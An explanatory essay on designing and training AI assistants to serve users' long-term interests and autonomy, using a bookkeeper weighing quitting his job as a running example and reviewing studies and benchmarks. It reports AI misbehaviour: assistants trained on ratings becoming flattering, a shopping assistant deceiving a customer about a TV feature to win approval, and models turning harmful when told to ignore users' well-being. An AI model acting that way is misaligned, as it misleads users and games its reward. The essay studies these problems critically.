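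An assistant that serves people's considered interests might have prevented some of that regret. People often ask for things when they're angry or don't know an important fact, and a good friend would point that out. But the assistant has to guess what the person would want on reflection. If it acts on that guess without telling them, they can't correct it, and the assistant is being paternalistic even if it guessed right.

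Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to send an angry email, and 30 of them would regret it. The assistant would fail those 30 by sending every email and the other 70 by refusing. It could ask each person whether to send the email now or keep it as a draft until morning. Answering takes a few seconds and lets people use what they know about the quarrel. Some will still choose badly, and if the assistant asks about every email, people will start clicking "send now" without thinking.

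The third approach is to help people find out what they value, for instance by asking what they would miss or whose opinion they fear. This suits questions that nobody else can answer, and it keeps people in the habit of consulting their own reactions. But getting only questions when you ask for help can be maddening, and the assistant may be withholding something useful. It can also still steer people by its choice of questions. Asking someone what they would miss about their job leads to different thoughts than asking what they would be glad to leave behind.

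Anthropic tries to combine these ideas by asking what someone would endorse on reflection, but this test has a weakness. If a man has discussed every decision with an assistant for five years, the assistant may have strongly influenced his reflections, so his approval of the arrangement is weaker evidence that it is good for him. It would be stronger evidence if he still approved after a month without the assistant, or after talking it over with people who knew him before he used it.

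### Whether to leave a job to care for a parent

A 54-year-old bookkeeper asks an assistant whether he should quit his job to look after his mother, who has fallen twice since the spring. He adds that he feels he ought to.

An assistant that tries only to give him what he seems to be asking for might say that caring for her would be loving and offer to write his resignation letter. He might feel relieved and hand it in the next morning, without learning that his employer would have given him six months of unpaid leave.

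If a man is considering leaving his job to care for his mother, an assistant that tries to protect his considered interests might predict that he will regret losing his income and pension. It recommends that he keep the job and hire a carer, and describes the strain on people who care for relatives full time. The prediction may be right for most people in his position. But he once promised his mother that he would look after her himself, and the recommendation doesn't account for this because the assistant never asked.

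An assistant designed to help him find his own answer might ask what he hopes to remember about this year, and whether he would still resign if nobody would think less of him for staying in his job. He may realise that he fears guilt more than having less money. But it is eleven at night, his mother needs someone with her on Monday, and he still doesn't know about the unpaid leave.

A better reply would start with facts that could change his decision: whether he can take leave or go part-time, how resigning would affect his pension, and what care his mother could get at home. It would then ask one or two questions that only the family can answer, including what his mother wants. It could suggest taking three months' leave before resigning, because a resignation is hard to undo. This draws on all three approaches. The assistant handles most of the facts and practicalities and leaves him to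 judge what matters most.

He might still reply that he is tired of questions and just wants to know what the assistant would do. People often ask their friends this, and refusing to answer would be paternalistic in its own way. The assistant can say which option it leans toward, why, and what would change its answer, but it shouldn't claim to know what is right for him.

### Why approval is a poor guide for training

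If asked for an immediate rating, the bookkeeper might score the resignation letter higher than the reply about leave and pensions, because the letter gave the permission to quit that the bookkeeper wanted. If developers trained a model on many ratings like that, it would learn to give permission.

We can treat a reply's rating as the sum of its real benefit and its surface appeal, such as warmth or flattery. If the two are unrelated and vary equally, a reply rated two standard deviations above average will, on average, be about 1.4 standard deviations above average in real benefit. Training on ratings then works fairly well, which helps explain why approval has been so useful for training assistants.

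Highly rated replies can be worse than usual when appeal varies more than benefit and the two are negatively correlated, as they may be when people want reassurance about a bad plan. If appeal varies twice as much as benefit and their correlation is −0.6, the same highly rated reply will on average be about a quarter of a standard deviation less beneficial than usual. Training harder on the ratings would then make the assistant more popular but less useful. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how training on ratings can improve an assistant on most subjects and make it worse on a few.

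In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Ratings can also mislead in less obvious ways. Kirk and colleagues found that people's short-term preferences overestimate how much they will go on liking a warm AI.

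### Asking again once the consequences are known

One remedy is to wait, perhaps a year, before asking the bookkeeper to rate the advice. But by then he may not remember what the assistant said, and developers want to train the next model now. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the advice's consequences instead.

In one example, a customer asks a shopping assistant for a television with a certain feature, but the shop's records don't show whether a particular model has it. If raters judge the conversation as soon as it ends, the assistant gets the best rating by implying that the model has the feature. In hindsight simulation, raters first learn what would happen next, for example that the customer buys the television and finds the feature missing. The deception then lowers the assistant's rating, so training discourages it.

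In experiments on shopping, restaurant recommendations and choosing online courses, models trained on hindsight ratings served users' real goals better than models trained on immediate ratings. Liang and colleagues also tested the shopping assistants with people, who made better purchases with the hindsight-trained version and were less likely to regret them. The researchers argue mathematically that the method can help even when the AI simulates the outcomes, because a rating given after a simulated outcome depends less on expectations the assistant has raised.

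The next two years of the bookkeeper's family life are harder to simulate than a missing feature. His judgement of his decision to resign would also depend on when someone asked him. After a month at home he might be glad he resigned, after a year he might be exhausted and short of money, and after his mother's death he might be glad again. Whoever designs the training has to choose among these moments, and in doing so takes a position on what makes a life go well.

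Asking people to rate a conversation later also helps only if they have discovered what went wrong. Claude users who had adopted a false belief still tended to rate the conversation highly, and waiting a year won't change their rating if they still believe it.

### Scoring replies for well-being and autonomy

Developers can also test directly for the behaviour they want. *HumaneBench* (2025), by the organisation Building Humane Technology, tested leading models on about 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. AI graders scored the replies on principles such as respecting the user's attention and protecting their long-term well-being. The models did better when told to put well-being first, but about two-thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard it.

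That second result matters because many people use a model through another company's app, and that company writes the model's instructions. A model that behaves well by default may not protect the users of a companion app if the app's developer instructs it to keep them talking.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models support users' autonomy, including whether they ask clarifying questions, encourage learning, leave important decisions to the user and avoid manipulating the user's values. Support was low to moderate overall and did not consistently improve as models became more capable. Anthropic's models did best on the whole but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single score for autonomy support can hide a serious weakness.

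*SpecEval* (2025) tests whether models follow their developers' published guidelines, and reports significant gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI also acknowledge gaps more generally. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

These tests are cheap and quick, so developers can run them on every new model before release. But they score replies, not what happens to people. A reply that urges a lonely man to ring his brother would probably score well whether or not he rings. Training models to raise these scores may also repeat the problem with approval, except that the model would learn to write what an AI grader scores highly instead of what a person likes.

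### Questions or ready-made sentences

A few experiments have compared designs by testing them on people. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, asked 401 people to spend at least 15 minutes writing about what they were grateful for. Some wrote a letter to a particular person, and others reflected on the good things in their lives. The researchers also randomly assigned each person one of two kinds of help from GPT-4o.

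One kind of assistant only asked questions. When the writer stopped typing for 20 seconds, a question appeared beside the text, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. The other kind finished people's sentences. After a pause of about a second, it showed faint text the writer could accept by pressing a key. One person who had begun a letter to "Baba" saw the suggestion "thank you for always being there for me".

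Life satisfaction, gratitude and positive feelings rose overall, but so did negative feelings. On a scale from −24 to 24, the balance of positive over negative feelings improved by about 0.8 to 1.6 points among people who got sentences but did not improve among those who got questions. People also found the sentences easier and more pleasant to use.

People who got questions also claimed more of the text as their own when they used a slider to divide ownership between themselves and the AI, although a separate ownership questionnaire showed no difference. In written comments, 12% of them said the help had made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those who got sentences.

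So the design that took over more of the writing also did more for people's mood, which suggests that protecting autonomy and making people feel better may not always go together. The difference is small, though, and the researchers compared the two designs on six measures without adjusting for the number of tests. Also, 16% of the people who were supposed to get questions reported error messages or help that never appeared, compared with 11% of those who were supposed to get sentences.

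Even when the AI offered to finish their sentences, people accepted on average only 12% of its suggestions in letters and 18% in reflections. Those who accepted more felt that the text was less their own, and their well-being did not improve significantly more than other people's. Some disliked the idea of such help for a personal letter, and one called the suggestions "fake and inauthentic".

Bui and colleagues did not include a group that wrote without AI. Gratitude exercises have a small benefit on their own, so the AI may have added nothing to that benefit, or even reduced it. Bui and colleagues also measured well-being right after the writing, but a letter's effects may depend more on what happens when the other person reads it and on whether the writer feels able to call the words their own.

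### Making people think first

Designers can also slow people down. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people how to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some saw an AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click to see it.

People who faced one of these obstacles followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who got a suggestion and explanation straight away, though they still followed some. But the designs that reduced overreliance most also got the worst ratings from users. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, so the obstacles may help least the people who are most inclined to accept the AI's suggestions.

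Thinking first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is usually right, this resistance can lead to more mistakes.

A 30-second delay before the bookkeeper sends his resignation takes little of his time, but the same delay before each of 100 everyday questions adds up to 50 minutes, most of it on questions like how long to boil an egg. It therefore makes sense to save delays for decisions that are important and hard to reverse, and to let people turn them off. A company that earns more when people use its assistant more has little reason to add even these delays, since users may switch to a rival that answers at once.

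### What users can do

The habit with the most direct support is writing down an answer before asking for the AI's. One line is enough, such as "I think I should stay, mainly because of the pension". This gives the user something to compare with the reply and reduces the risk of mistaking the assistant's view for one they already held. The radiologists' results suggest that when the two answers differ, it helps to look for the reason instead of automatically defending the first one.

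The Turkish mathematics experiment suggests that people who want to learn something should ask for hints instead of answers. A student can tell an ordinary assistant to give only hints, but will need some self-discipline not to ask for the full answer.

Users may also benefit from asking another person some of the questions they would otherwise ask an assistant, as some participants did in a trial where they gave up AI for two weeks. The trial tested a complete break, so it is only a guess that calling a sister once a week about a recipe would also make someone less lonely.

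### Which aims have been tested on people

| Stated aim | Evidence from people | Evidence from model outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid flattery | After talking to a critical AI, people were more willing to apologise than after a flattering one | Leading models often side with users who behaved badly |
| Help people learn | Hints avoided most of the harm that full answers did to exam results | *HumanAgencyBench* scores whether models encourage learning |
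| Leave people in charge of their own words | Questions increased one measure of ownership, straight after writing | None described here |
| Leave important decisions to the user | None described here for advice about a person's life | *HumanAgencyBench* |
| Serve long-term well-being | None described here for a model trained on either company's document | *HumaneBench* |

The experiments with people mostly tested single features over short periods. None tested whether people live better with an assistant that follows the constitution or the Model Spec than with one that simply follows instructions.

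AI companies could test how an assistant's training affects its users by randomly assigning volunteers to one of two versions for six months, one trained for immediate approval and the other to support people's own judgement. At the end, they could ask the volunteers how lonely they were, which decisions they regretted and how well they managed a few tasks without AI. To detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, the trial would need about 78,000 people, fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.
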